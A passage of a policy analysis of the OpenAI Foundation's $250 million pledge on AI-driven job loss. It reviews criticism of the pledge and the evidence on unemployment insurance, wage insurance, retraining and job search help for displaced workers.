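The sum looks much larger as a budget for trials. The cash payments in the OpenResearch study total $39.6 million, so the Foundation could cover the payments in six trials of that size, though not the researchers' costs as well. If it instead gave displaced workers $1,000 a month, the whole $250 million would support about 20,800 people for a year, fewer than some single companies have laid off in a year.

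At $250 million, the program is also large compared with the Foundation's other early announcements. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and Zaremba wrote in June that the resilience program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but both sums were closer to reaching recipients. The $250 million would be a quarter of the $1 billion that Taylor planned for the year from March 2026 if the Foundation spent it all within that year, which it has not promised to do.

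So the money can pay for experiments and technical help for governments, but not for general relief. It could still help many more people than it supports directly if a state or Congress adopts a policy because a trial succeeded.

### Objections about size and pace

In January, Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker that focuses on low-income workers, criticized OpenAI's first round of giving, which totaled $40.5 million. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits" given OpenAI's resources. The May commitment is six times as large, but the criticism is still reasonable, because the foundation has set aside a fifth of one percent of its wealth for a change it expects and that Siddarth and Zaremba call probably "the most significant economic shift in generations."

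*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the Foundation's $250 million commitment was 0.05% of the company, one-hundredth of the proportion Anthropic pledged. But this comparison leaves out the 26% of OpenAI that the Foundation already holds for charitable purposes. The Foundation has not reserved any fixed part of that stake for sharing AI's gains.

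Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) mentions one defense of the small sum, which is that the Foundation cannot quickly turn its shares into cash for grants. Even SiliconSnark's *OpenAI Just Budgeted $250 Million for the “Oops, We Automated Your Job” Fund* (2026), a satirical blog post, concedes that the $250 million is "not a tiny side pot".

The Foundation's giving has also grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December 4, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars. If that is right, the Foundation reached its $1 billion goal in less than the planned year, at least in commitments. This is a good answer to the charge that it hardly gives anything away, but it weakens the excuse about shares, because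 a charity that can commit $1 billion in eight months could probably have found more than $250 million for jobs. The total doesn't show how much went to displaced workers.

Critics of the Foundation's timing can cite its own words. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that the window to get this right "is shorter than we're used to", yet they allowed up to seven months before announcing a first initiative. Soni and Seetharaman noted that companies including Block and Standard Chartered had already cited AI efficiencies when cutting jobs. A trial announced in December 2026 that enrolled people during 2027 and followed them for a year could not produce results before 2028. The Not For Private Gain lawyers, who object to the Foundation's slow pace in general, could fairly cite this program as an example.

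*OpenAI prepares for AI's economic shock*, from the technology newsletter The Deep View, is more sympathetic and describes the pledge as an attempt to learn which approaches work before a crisis arrives. Careful trials take time, and a badly designed one can waste years. The need for such trials explains a delay in testing a new kind of dividend better than a delay in helping a state fix its unemployment claims system, where many of the problems are already known.

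### Objections about independence and motive

Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit concerned with the tech industry's effects on the economy, criticized the Foundation before the May announcement. She told the Chronicle that it was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. In Vox, she predicted that the Foundation and the company would "never" make a decision that was bad for the company. Both comments apply directly to a program that may study higher taxes on AI profits.

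Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation offered an alternative in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable wealth went to new, separately governed foundations, such as the California Endowment. A foundation like that could fund research that hurt the insurer without asking the insurer's directors. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, shares most of its directors with the company.

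Taylor argues that the link helps the charity because the Foundation's stake gains value as the company succeeds. This argument has some merit for a program on job losses. If AI replaces many workers, OpenAI may well be worth more, so the Foundation would have the most money when people most need help. The argument would fail if a rival's AI caused the job losses, or if a collapse in AI shares set off a recession. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition, more than 60 organizations that campaigned over the restructuring, wants the Foundation to diversify its assets for this reason.

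Some people also compare the Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company and uses the wealth to fund research. Critics answer that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

The evidence on how the Foundation treats its critics is mixed. PICO California, a community organizing network and a member of the coalition, received $450,000 in the first grant round. Its director said the grant carried no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. But during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications and information about any links to Musk. Advocates called this intimidation. A researcher considering applying for a grant to study job losses at OpenAI's customers could reasonably take both facts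 into account.

Funding can also influence research without explicit pressure. When OpenAI started a $2 million grant program on AI's harms in 2025, some critics called it "grantwashing", because taking a company's money gives researchers a conflict of interest. The risk is greater with $250 million, which could make the Foundation one of the main funders of research on AI and jobs. Siddarth and Zaremba promise to support "independent" measurement and an independent field of research, but they do not describe any protection for that independence, such as an outside panel to choose grantees or a guaranteed right to publish unwelcome results.

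The pledge also does not appear to be legally binding. The Foundation made it in a blog post that repeatedly uses phrases such as "we intend" and "we expect". Howard warned in January that a $130 billion nonprofit with no duty to distribute its money was a significant development for the charitable sector. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, feared that other founders would learn to use the nonprofit form to attract trust and then "cash out". The Foundation can reply that its assets must serve its charitable mission, and that a public charity is free to wait for good projects. But the duty to serve that mission is broad enough to allow spending the $250 million on almost anything related to AI and the economy.

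The Deep View considers the pledge good public relations at a time of growing resentment toward AI, and notes that a weak economy would make it harder for OpenAI to sell its services. It also considers the program consistent with OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone. These motives can coexist, and they don't make a trial less useful. They matter more when the Foundation chooses what to fund, because an AI company can more easily support training people to use AI than a tax on its own profits.

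Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, said in Beaty's report that people tend to look at where the money goes, but that it is equally important whether the product serves humanity as its makers intended. On this view, the Foundation influences jobs most through its control of OpenAI, which sells AI to employers.

Zaremba responds that no company can solve the problem through its products alone. He told the journalist Alex Heath that people could still lose their jobs however safe OpenAI's own models are. He also compared AI to fire and electricity, which nobody could "align" with human wishes. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, observes that the word "resilience" implies that AI's advance is inevitable and that society has to withstand it. Zaremba is partly right, since employers could buy similar tools from OpenAI's rivals. But OpenAI could still, for example,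 ask large customers to give workers notice before automating their jobs, and the May post contains no commitment of that kind.

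## Income support after a job loss: unemployment insurance and wage-loss insurance

Two of the measures Siddarth and Zaremba listed in May would pay workers directly. Unemployment insurance pays people while they look for work, and wage-loss insurance pays them after they take a new job at lower pay. The United States has had unemployment insurance since the 1930s. Its only federal wage-loss insurance was part of a program that has taken no new groups of workers since July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The "expanded" wage-loss insurance in the May post would therefore require an almost entirely new program.

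### Who receives unemployment insurance

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program under federal rules and funds it mostly through taxes on employers. Chiarenza explains the three general conditions for receiving benefits in *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* Applicants must usually have lost their job through a layoff or the end of a contract, rather than by quitting or through misconduct. They must have worked and earned enough in a recent period, typically about a year. They must also be available for work and looking for it. Savings don't count against applicants, so a laid-off manager can qualify as easily as a cashier.

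Unemployment insurance payments replace about 40% of a worker's previous weekly pay on average. They last for up to 26 weeks in most states but only 12 in some. The average payment in the second quarter of 2025 was $451 a week, ranging from $221 in Mississippi to $738 in Washington, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. States cap the weekly amount, so well-paid workers get back a smaller share. For someone who earned $90,000 a year, $451 a week would be about a quarter of the lost pay.

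Only 28% of unemployed people received benefits in 2025, with state rates ranging from 52% in Minnesota to 8% in Florida. Many of the rest never qualified, such as people who quit their jobs. Cramer and Nunn (2026), in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs*, estimate that the eligible share of unemployed people fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, while the share receiving benefits fell by more than nine points. They attribute much of the fall in eligibility to shorter state time limits on benefits and longer spells of unemployment. The average spell in 2024 was 21.6 weeks, far longer than a 12-week limit.

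Many people who qualify never claim benefits. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) estimates from 1996–2016 survey data that the share of eligible people who collected benefits ranged from 45% to 88% across states. Some people don't claim because they expect to find work soon, and others find the process too much trouble or wrongly believe they don't qualify. Minneapolis Fed researchers who phoned state offices waited more than half an hour or never reached a person in 26 states. Twenty states offer the application only in English.

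Unemployment insurance and wage-loss insurance both leave out people who have not yet been hired. For example, an accounting graduate may find that likely employers now use AI for entry-level work. With no layoff and no earnings record, the graduate cannot collect unemployment insurance, however long the search lasts. Wage-loss insurance would not help either, because it is based on the difference between an old wage and a new one. This gap could matter a great deal, because employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. Unemployment claims would then hardly rise, even if AI was making work much harder to find.

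### The payment delays of 2020

In spring 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new unemployment claims rose from just over 200,000 a week to more than six million. State agencies had small staffs after years of low unemployment. Many still ran their claims systems on decades-old software written in COBOL, a language few younger programmers know. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew it. Websites crashed, phone lines jammed, and many people waited weeks or months for their first payment.

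Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because many states could not quickly reprogram their old computer systems to replace a set percentage of each worker's pay. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

This is the practical case for the May post's promise to invest in governments' capacity to deliver. Besides new software, a charity could pay for translated forms, more phone staff or a tool that checks whether someone qualifies. It could measure the results fairly easily by counting the days between a claim and the first payment, and the number of eligible applicants who give up. States have little spare money for such work. *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment*, from the workers' rights group NELP, argues that many states are already falling short because the number of people they pay has not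 kept pace with rising unemployment.

Better administration has limits, though, because only legislators can change the rules on who qualifies. The share of jobless workers receiving benefits reached 76% in early 2021, when temporary federal rules covered many more people, and fell to 26.8% in the year to August 2022 because the rules had changed, according to figures from The Century Foundation, a think tank. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from Equitable Growth, an economic research group in Washington, adds that the size and length of payments would also leave workers exposed in a large disruption.

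### How wage-loss insurance works

Wage-loss insurance, which economists usually call wage insurance, starts where unemployment insurance generally ends, when someone takes a full-time job. The American version belonged to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In the form that began in 2009, it worked as follows:

1. Workers or their representatives asked the Department of Labor to certify that foreign trade had caused the layoffs at their workplace.
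2. A worker aged 50 or over then found a new job, normally full-time, that paid less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year.
3. The program paid half of the difference between the old wage and the new one.
4. Payments ended after two years, or sooner if they reached $10,000 in total or the worker's new pay rose above $50,000.

These terms come from the Pennsylvania Office of Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)*. The two years began when the worker started a new job or used up unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so a very long job search left less time for payments.

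Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000. The program pays half of the $15,000 gap, which is $7,500 a year or $625 a month, so the worker's income in the first year is $52,500. After 16 months the payments total $10,000 and stop, leaving the worker with $45,000 a year.

A $50 million pilot, a fifth of the Foundation's commitment, could pay the full $10,000 to 5,000 people before overheads. It would probably reach more, because most people lose less than the worker in the example. Among recipients of the American payments, 85% never reached a cap, and the average amount received was about $5,600. At that average, $50 million would pay for about 8,900 people.

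The payment also makes more jobs worth taking. For someone who used to earn $50,000, a job at $40,000 is temporarily worth $45,000. This gives people more reason to look for work, so they should return to work sooner. Employers tend to offer lower pay to people who have been out of work for a long time, which makes an early return more valuable. Unconditional cash doesn't create this incentive, because people receive it whether or not they work.

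### What happened at age 50

The best American evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which used the program's minimum age of 50 as a natural experiment. When a plant closes, workers aged 49 and 51 have similar prospects, but only the older ones can get wage insurance immediately. The economists used government employment records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to look for a sudden change in employment and earnings at age 50. They excluded people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs.

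The rules for federal disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the economists also studied workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoffs, the employment rate jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 in the approved group and fell by 7.7 points in the denied group. The estimated effect of wage insurance is roughly the difference, about 16 or 17 points.

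Over the first two years, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points, and the effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is 27% above the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from getting back to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to move into a different industry, which had been one of the hopes for the policy.

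Hyman and colleagues calculate that the program more than paid for itself. Higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits brought the government about $10,800 per eligible worker, while payments and administration probably cost around $3,100. If the Foundation funded a pilot, governments would collect the savings, so it would be reasonable for a charity to test wage insurance and for a government to take it over.

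Nearly half of the two-year employment effect comes from the drop in employment among workers denied wage insurance. If those workers responded unusually strongly to the disability rules, the estimate is too high. The economists checked this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules do not change. Employment in the approved group then fell by about as much as it had in the denied group at 50, which supports their method. Even without the denied group, the estimated savings exceed the program's costs.

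The estimated earnings gain also depends on which workplaces are included. The main estimate covers only those where the economists expected many people to use the insurance, which make up about half of all approved applications. When they varied this restriction, the gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

Instead of wage insurance, the younger workers could get longer unemployment benefits if they trained, and people in training are often not working. Comparing wage insurance with this option could make it look better in the first two years than comparing it with ordinary unemployment insurance would. Simulations by Hyman and colleagues suggest that this does not explain their results. But an earlier study of Virginia records, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and training might have similar effects in the long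 run.

### Canada's less encouraging trial

Canada tested a more generous version in the mid-1990s, with much weaker results. The Earnings Supplement Project enrolled 8,144 displaced workers in five places, including Toronto and Winnipeg, and offered the supplement to a randomly chosen half. All had spent at least three years in their old jobs. The rules differed from the American ones in several ways:

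| | United States, from 2009 | Canadian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 and over | No age-50 requirement |
| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% | 75% |
| Maximum payment | $10,000 in total | C$250 a week |
| Deadline for finding a job | None, but a long search used up payment time | 26 weeks |
| Start of the two years | New job or end of unemployment benefits | Date of the offer |

*Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) found that offering the supplement raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the trial began, people offered the supplement were earning 4.6% less than the control group, perhaps because some had accepted worse jobs. They also spent about as long on unemployment benefits as the control group, so the government saved nothing on benefits, and the trial cost it a net C$1,340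 for each person offered the supplement.

Only two in ten people offered the supplement ever received a payment. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reports that those who did got C$8,705 on average over 64 weeks. The supplement helped them substantially. Voyer, who ran the organization that carried out the trial, concludes that such a program can work well as compensation but that governments should not expect it to speed up the return to work very much.

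The 26-week deadline is probably the main reason for the difference between the two countries. Six in ten Canadians with the offer did not find a job in time to receive payments. More than 30% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks. The American scheme had the same deadline before 2009, and few people received payments then either. Germany also tried wage insurance for older workers, but required them to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

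The deadline doesn't fully explain the difference between the Canadian and American results. If money made people search harder, a deadline should have made them hurry, but Canadians in focus groups said they considered a wider range of jobs without searching harder. Age may also matter, since the American estimate applies to people of about 50, who often have the most trouble finding work. The Canadian trial also had the stronger design, because it assigned the offer at random. It might be reasonable to expect a new program without a deadline to produce results between the two.

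A new randomized trial could settle much of this, but it would need many more participants than it paid. If only two in ten people collected money, as in Canada, the trial would have to make the offer to 25,000 people to pay 5,000, and it would also have to follow a control group.

### Does it subsidize bad jobs?

One objection is that wage insurance encourages people to settle for low pay, and that employers then offer less because they know the public will make up part of the difference. The 4.6% fall in earnings in Canada gives some support to the first part. In the American data, Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs. Their first employers were about as large and as old as those of ineligible workers, and their pay grew at a similar rate. Eligible workers may have been willing to accept lower offers but received better ones because they had spent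 less time out of work.

If a national wage-loss insurance program covered most displaced workers, employers might cut wages because they would know that many applicants had a subsidy. Employers could not do this in the American program because they did not know which applicants were eligible, and fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were. Insured workers might also get jobs that uninsured people would otherwise have taken. A small pilot cannot detect either problem, but a larger one could if it offered insurance to most displaced workers in some cities and to very few in others, and then compared wages and employment among everyone in those cities.

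### Proving that AI caused the loss

A program limited to workers displaced by AI needs a way to determine who qualifies. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government had to determine which workers had been displaced by imports, and it often did so badly. In the program's first six-plus years, it received 26 applications and approved none, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Approval rates fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help.

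The program also missed most of the people it was meant to help. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the program covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. Equitable Growth concludes that officials put too much effort into keeping out workers who didn't qualify.

Job losses from AI would be harder to trace than job losses from trade. Imports pass through customs, and a factory that moves to Mexico leaves an empty building. Suppose a bank installs a customer service chatbot, closes branches and moves some work to India in the same year, then lays off 300 people. No record shows which of the 300 lost their jobs to the chatbot. The bank may not know either, and it might credit AI to impress investors or blame the economy to avoid bad publicity.

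Equitable Growth suggests that a program could avoid investigating each layoff by presuming that anyone who loses a job in certain high-risk occupations qualifies. This would be much faster, though officials would still have to draw up the list, and workers in occupations just left off it would have a grievance. A program for AI losses could also be unfair, giving a former software engineer generous help while a cleaner who lost a job when a restaurant closed got only ordinary benefits.

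The simplest approach is to cover workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Wage-loss insurance is well suited to this because the payment depends on the worker's old and new wages, and states already hold earnings records for most employees. A program could cover anyone who loses a long-held job and takes a lower-paid one. It would cost more than a program limited to losses caused by AI, but it would not need investigators to determine the cause. In a pilot, the Foundation could keep the extra cost manageable by limiting the number of places.

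### Would it work for office workers?

The American results come mostly from people who lost fairly ordinary jobs. Those in the approved group had earned about $45,000 a year on average, and 17% had a college degree, compared with 28% of displaced workers nationally. Some had worked in services. Hyman and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect by education, sex, race or local unemployment rate. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the effect would be similar for workers such as 35-year-old financial analysts.

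Under the old limits, that analyst would get nothing if their pay fell from $90,000 to $55,000, because the new wage is above the $50,000 ceiling. Without the ceiling, the insurance would pay half of the gap, or $17,500 a year, and reach the $10,000 cap in about seven months. That would cover only a seventh of the $70,000 lost over two years. A version for office workers would need higher limits, so it would either cover fewer people for the same money or need a much larger budget. It would also send public money to people who still earn more than many taxpayers.

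The greater uncertainty is whether there will be jobs to take. A laid-off factory worker could move to a warehouse or a hospital because those employers were still hiring. If AI reduces demand for many kinds of office work at once, the occupations closest to a displaced analyst's old job may be shrinking too. Voyer warned that a supplement is unlikely to succeed where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Two years of payments are also enough only if the worker's wages recover, or the worker can adjust to the lower pay, by then. Someone whose main skill has permanently lost its value might need help for longer.

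### Proposals since 2025

Some recent proposals combine the two kinds of insurance. *Resilient by Design*, a 2025 proposal by the economist Ioana Marinescu, would offer displaced workers "AI Adjustment Insurance", made up of longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Marinescu intends it for a future in which people can still find other work. If AI causes large and lasting joblessness, she would shift the emphasis to a guaranteed income. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for new protection before mass layoffs begin, especially for workers in white-collar fields such as law, accounting and software. Anthropic's US policy framework adds stronger measures as disruption grows, much like the automatic triggers OpenAI proposed in April 2026.

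Congress has focused on data collection and training rather than income support. These are the main subjects of the six bills on AI and jobs that members introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* by GovAI, an AI policy research group. Some of the bills would require attributing layoffs to AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably. Separately, Rep. Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance. That could restore federal help for people who lose their jobs to imports, but workers replaced by software would still need a different program.

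## Retraining, job search help and workers' say over AI

Siddarth and Zaremba were right to describe the evidence on traditional retraining as "mixed", but the results depend on the type of program. The main federal training program has shown little sign of raising earnings, while several smaller programs that prepare people for one well-paid industry have raised them for years. Job search help costs less than training and did more good in the government's national trial.

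### The national trial of federal job training

The US government pays for training mainly through two programs, one for low-income adults and one for people who have lost jobs. Both ran under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 until the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced it in 2014. The Labor Department hired the research firm Mathematica to test them in what became known as the WIA Gold Standard Evaluation. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups:

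- basic services, such as job listings and a room with computers;
- basic services plus staff help, such as skills assessments and one-on-one advice;
- all of these plus access to federally funded training.

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* found that people with access to funded training earned no more over 30 months than those who had only staff help. Training was a net cost to both trainees and taxpayers, mainly because people gave up earnings while they studied. The courses themselves are fairly cheap. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) puts current spending at $500 million a year for about 200,000 training vouchers, or about $2,500 each.

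This is weaker evidence against training than it first appears. Only half of the people with access to funded training took any course, and 41% of those with staff help alone found training elsewhere, so the groups' training rates differed by just nine percentage points. If training had raised each additional trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, average pay among people with access to funded training would have risen by only $90, which the researchers could easily have missed. Mathematica itself calls the result on training inconclusive.

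Still, there were signs that the courses did not suit local employers. Of the people with access to funded training who studied for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it, and about one in five trainees dropped out of a course. The timing was also bad, because unemployment was about 8% and the programs' funding was at its lowest in more than a decade. About a quarter of participants had not worked in the previous five years, so their problems differed from those of people recently laid off.

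### Ten years of evidence on workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program that included wage insurance, also paid for retraining. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimates the program's effect using records on about 300,000 displaced workers. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved more applications than others. Two groups of workers laid off from the same industry could therefore get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their job prospects, so comparing them is close to running a randomized trial.

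Workers who used the program gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, the program made workers more likely to change industries or move to another local labor market.

But the yearly advantage shrank until it disappeared in the tenth year. Hyman suspects the skills went out of date, and part of his evidence is that the decline appeared only in states where training was short. This is a warning for programs that retrain workers displaced by AI, since a skill learned in 2027 could lose its value much faster.

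The help was also expensive, averaging $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for extended unemployment benefits over two years. Hyman estimates an annual return of between zero and 9.1%, and considers this a low estimate because some approved workers never used the program. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to training rather than the benefits, but cannot fully separate their effects because approval made workers eligible for both.

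### Training for one industry

The best results come from programs that train people for a single industry with good jobs nearby. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants, most of them low-income and without a college degree. The evaluations cover Per Scholas, WorkAdvance, Project QUEST and Year Up. Per Scholas trains people in New York for information technology (IT) jobs. WorkAdvance tested a common approach at four organizations, including Per Scholas. Project QUEST supports adults in San Antonio through health care courses at community colleges. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship.

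In each case, staff screened the applicants, and researchers then chose at random who got a place. The others could look for training elsewhere, so the gains below are relative to whatever help people found on their own.

| Program | People in trial | Length of training | Early earnings gain | Later earnings gain | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, within WorkAdvance | 690 | 15 weeks | 31% in years 2–3 | About $28,700 in total over five years | $4,459 |
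| WorkAdvance, all four sites | 2,564 | 2 to 32 weeks | 13% in years 2–3 | 12% in about year 6 | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Project QUEST | 410 | 1 to 3 years | 21% in year 6 | 15–20% in years 9–14 | $16,244 |
| Year Up | More than 2,500 | 1 year | Nearly 40% in year 2 | 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |

The costs for WorkAdvance and Year Up are net of the cost of similar services for the control group. Project QUEST's cost is in 2022 dollars and comes from the San Antonio Report, a local news site.

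Project QUEST has the longest record and shows why early results can mislead. Participants earned slightly less than the control group for the first two years because most were still studying. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports earnings gains of $5,726 in year nine and $4,616 in year eleven, though the year-eleven gain is statistically significant only at a looser threshold. The 14-year follow-up in Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* provides stronger evidence, with gains of about $6,000 a year. The trial was small and covered one industry in one city, so Social Programs That Work recommends repeating it elsewhere.

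A large percentage gain in earnings can also be modest in dollars. The WorkAdvance control group earned only about $14,600 a year, so a 13% gain was worth less than $2,000.

### Why these programs do better, and why they are hard to expand

The programs raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs, not by getting more people into work. WorkAdvance increased the share of participants working in the chosen industry from 21% to 45%. At Per Scholas, the most common job in that industry was computer user support, which paid about $49,000 a year nationally. The choice of industry may matter as much as the quality of the teaching. St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance site, trained people for work such as pest control. More of them entered that field, but it paid little more than their other options, and their earnings did not rise.

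Close contact with employers helps training staff choose which skills to teach. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and both versions of the program raised earnings in trials. Staff can also vouch for applicants whom an employer might otherwise reject for lacking the usual background.

An employer that pays to teach a widely useful skill may lose the worker to a competitor, so employers as a group provide too little of this training. An outside program does not face this risk, and a recognized certificate lets its graduates prove their skill to any employer. In the WorkAdvance trial, 54% of people offered a place at Per Scholas earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of the control group.

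WorkAdvance screened its applicants. Depending on the site, they had to read and do math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or have finished high school. They also had to meet requirements such as passing a drug test, and attend interviews that probably discouraged the less motivated. The control group passed the same screening, so it does not inflate the measured gains. But the results apply only to people who would pass, and employers may trust the graduates partly because staff selected them.

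To grow, a program must therefore either find more applicants who meet its standards or lower those standards, and Katz and colleagues consider the effect of lowering them an open question. Three later trials of health care programs that took the same general approach found no detectable earnings gains after up to three years. Those programs provided little more training than the control group got, and seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

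Many displaced office workers would pass the screening easily, but the pay would often disappoint them. Someone who earned $75,000 in insurance would take a pay cut of about a third by moving to a $49,000 job in computer support. AI may also take over some computer support, so the programs would need to keep reconsidering which jobs they train people for.

### What is known about retraining workers exposed to AI

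Most of these trials enrolled people before modern AI systems existed. The closest evidence on AI comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which uses federal training records from 2012 to 2024 to compare people who trained with similar people who got only job search help. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024.

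Most of that increase came from people moving into less exposed work, rather than from learning to work with AI. In an August 2025 version of the paper, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues also found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who trained for other jobs. Helping people leave exposed occupations therefore looks like a better investment than a general course in using AI, at least for the fairly low-paid people these programs serve.

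The $3,000 figure warrants caution. People who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, and matching the two groups on age, education and past earnings cannot fully correct for that. In the August version, the data covered only the first three quarters after people left the program and included complete occupation codes for just 22% of training spells. The gains were largest when employers were struggling to hire, which they may not be during a wave of layoffs caused by AI.

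Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the system as a whole. They examined about 23 million federal program records and found that only about 5% of participants got any training. Among those with adequate records, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Even trainees who succeeded usually got higher pay rather than less routine work, and some of that increase was probably a recovery from an unusually bad period just before they enrolled.

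Apprenticeships and courses customized for employers had some of the best results. Among participants, 71% improved on the researchers' combined measure of pay and routine work, compared with 58% of people who got no training. But only about 1% of records were complete enough to calculate the measure, and it leaves out people who did not find a job. Success rates fell with age, from 65% for people in their early twenties to about half for those in their late fifties.

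The two papers are compatible because one studies the minority of people who train, while the other mostly describes people who never do. They also measure different risks. Truck driving, the most common job after training in the records that Jacobs and Canedy studied, protects people from software that writes and answers questions, but not from self-driving vehicles.

A funder could start with the people least able to manage a job change alone. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers most exposed to AI are in jobs where people are generally well placed to find other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are in jobs where people tend to have a harder time because of low savings, age, narrow skills or few local openings. Women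 make up 86% of this group.

### Job search help and AI career guidance

In the national trial, staff help raised earnings, but funded training did not. People offered staff help earned about $3,300 more over three years than those who had only basic services, according to government records, or $7,100 more over 30 months, according to surveys. They were also more likely to get jobs with health insurance and paid holidays. Mathematica estimates a net benefit to society of $3,000 to $8,500 per person.

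The extra help was surprisingly small, averaging 27 minutes of one-on-one assistance, plus more workshops and assessments. Counselors may have helped by steering people toward better courses, since more of this group earned credentials. But one in five still had no job at the end of the study, and household incomes averaged only about $30,000.

As with wage-loss insurance, helping one applicant may simply take the job from another, and a trial that compares individuals can miss this. Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment by the economist Bruno Crépon and others that varied the share of young job seekers who got help in each area and chose at random which individuals got it. The researchers could then check whether people without help did worse where many others had it. Those without help did do worse when jobs were scarce, but not when unemployment was low.

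Some participants in the American trial, which took place during high unemployment, may therefore have taken jobs that other job seekers would have gotten. This problem would be serious if AI eliminated many office jobs at once. Job search help is most useful when employers have openings they cannot fill. For example, it could persuade a laid-off claims processor to consider a billing job that a hospital is struggling to fill.

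AI tools could make such advice much cheaper. People with federal training vouchers can choose from more than 75,000 programs but have no comparable data on how well each one works, and Jacobs and Canedy suggest that AI could help them decide. Siddarth and Zaremba also want AI to help people make career decisions. Neither pair cites a trial in which AI guidance raised earnings, so the results for human counselors justify testing these tools but don't show that they work.

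AI tools would also be limited by the missing data. Without data on which local courses lead to jobs, a tool will give confident advice based on little more than course descriptions. If it also recommends the same few occupations to thousands of people, they will compete for the same jobs. A good trial would compare AI guidance with a human counselor and with ordinary self-service, and would vary, from city to city, the share of job seekers who use the tool.

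### What influence over AI can look like at work

Training and job search help usually begin after an employer has decided to cut jobs. The May post also expressed interest in giving workers "agency over AI deployment", and existing contracts and laws offer several models for doing this.

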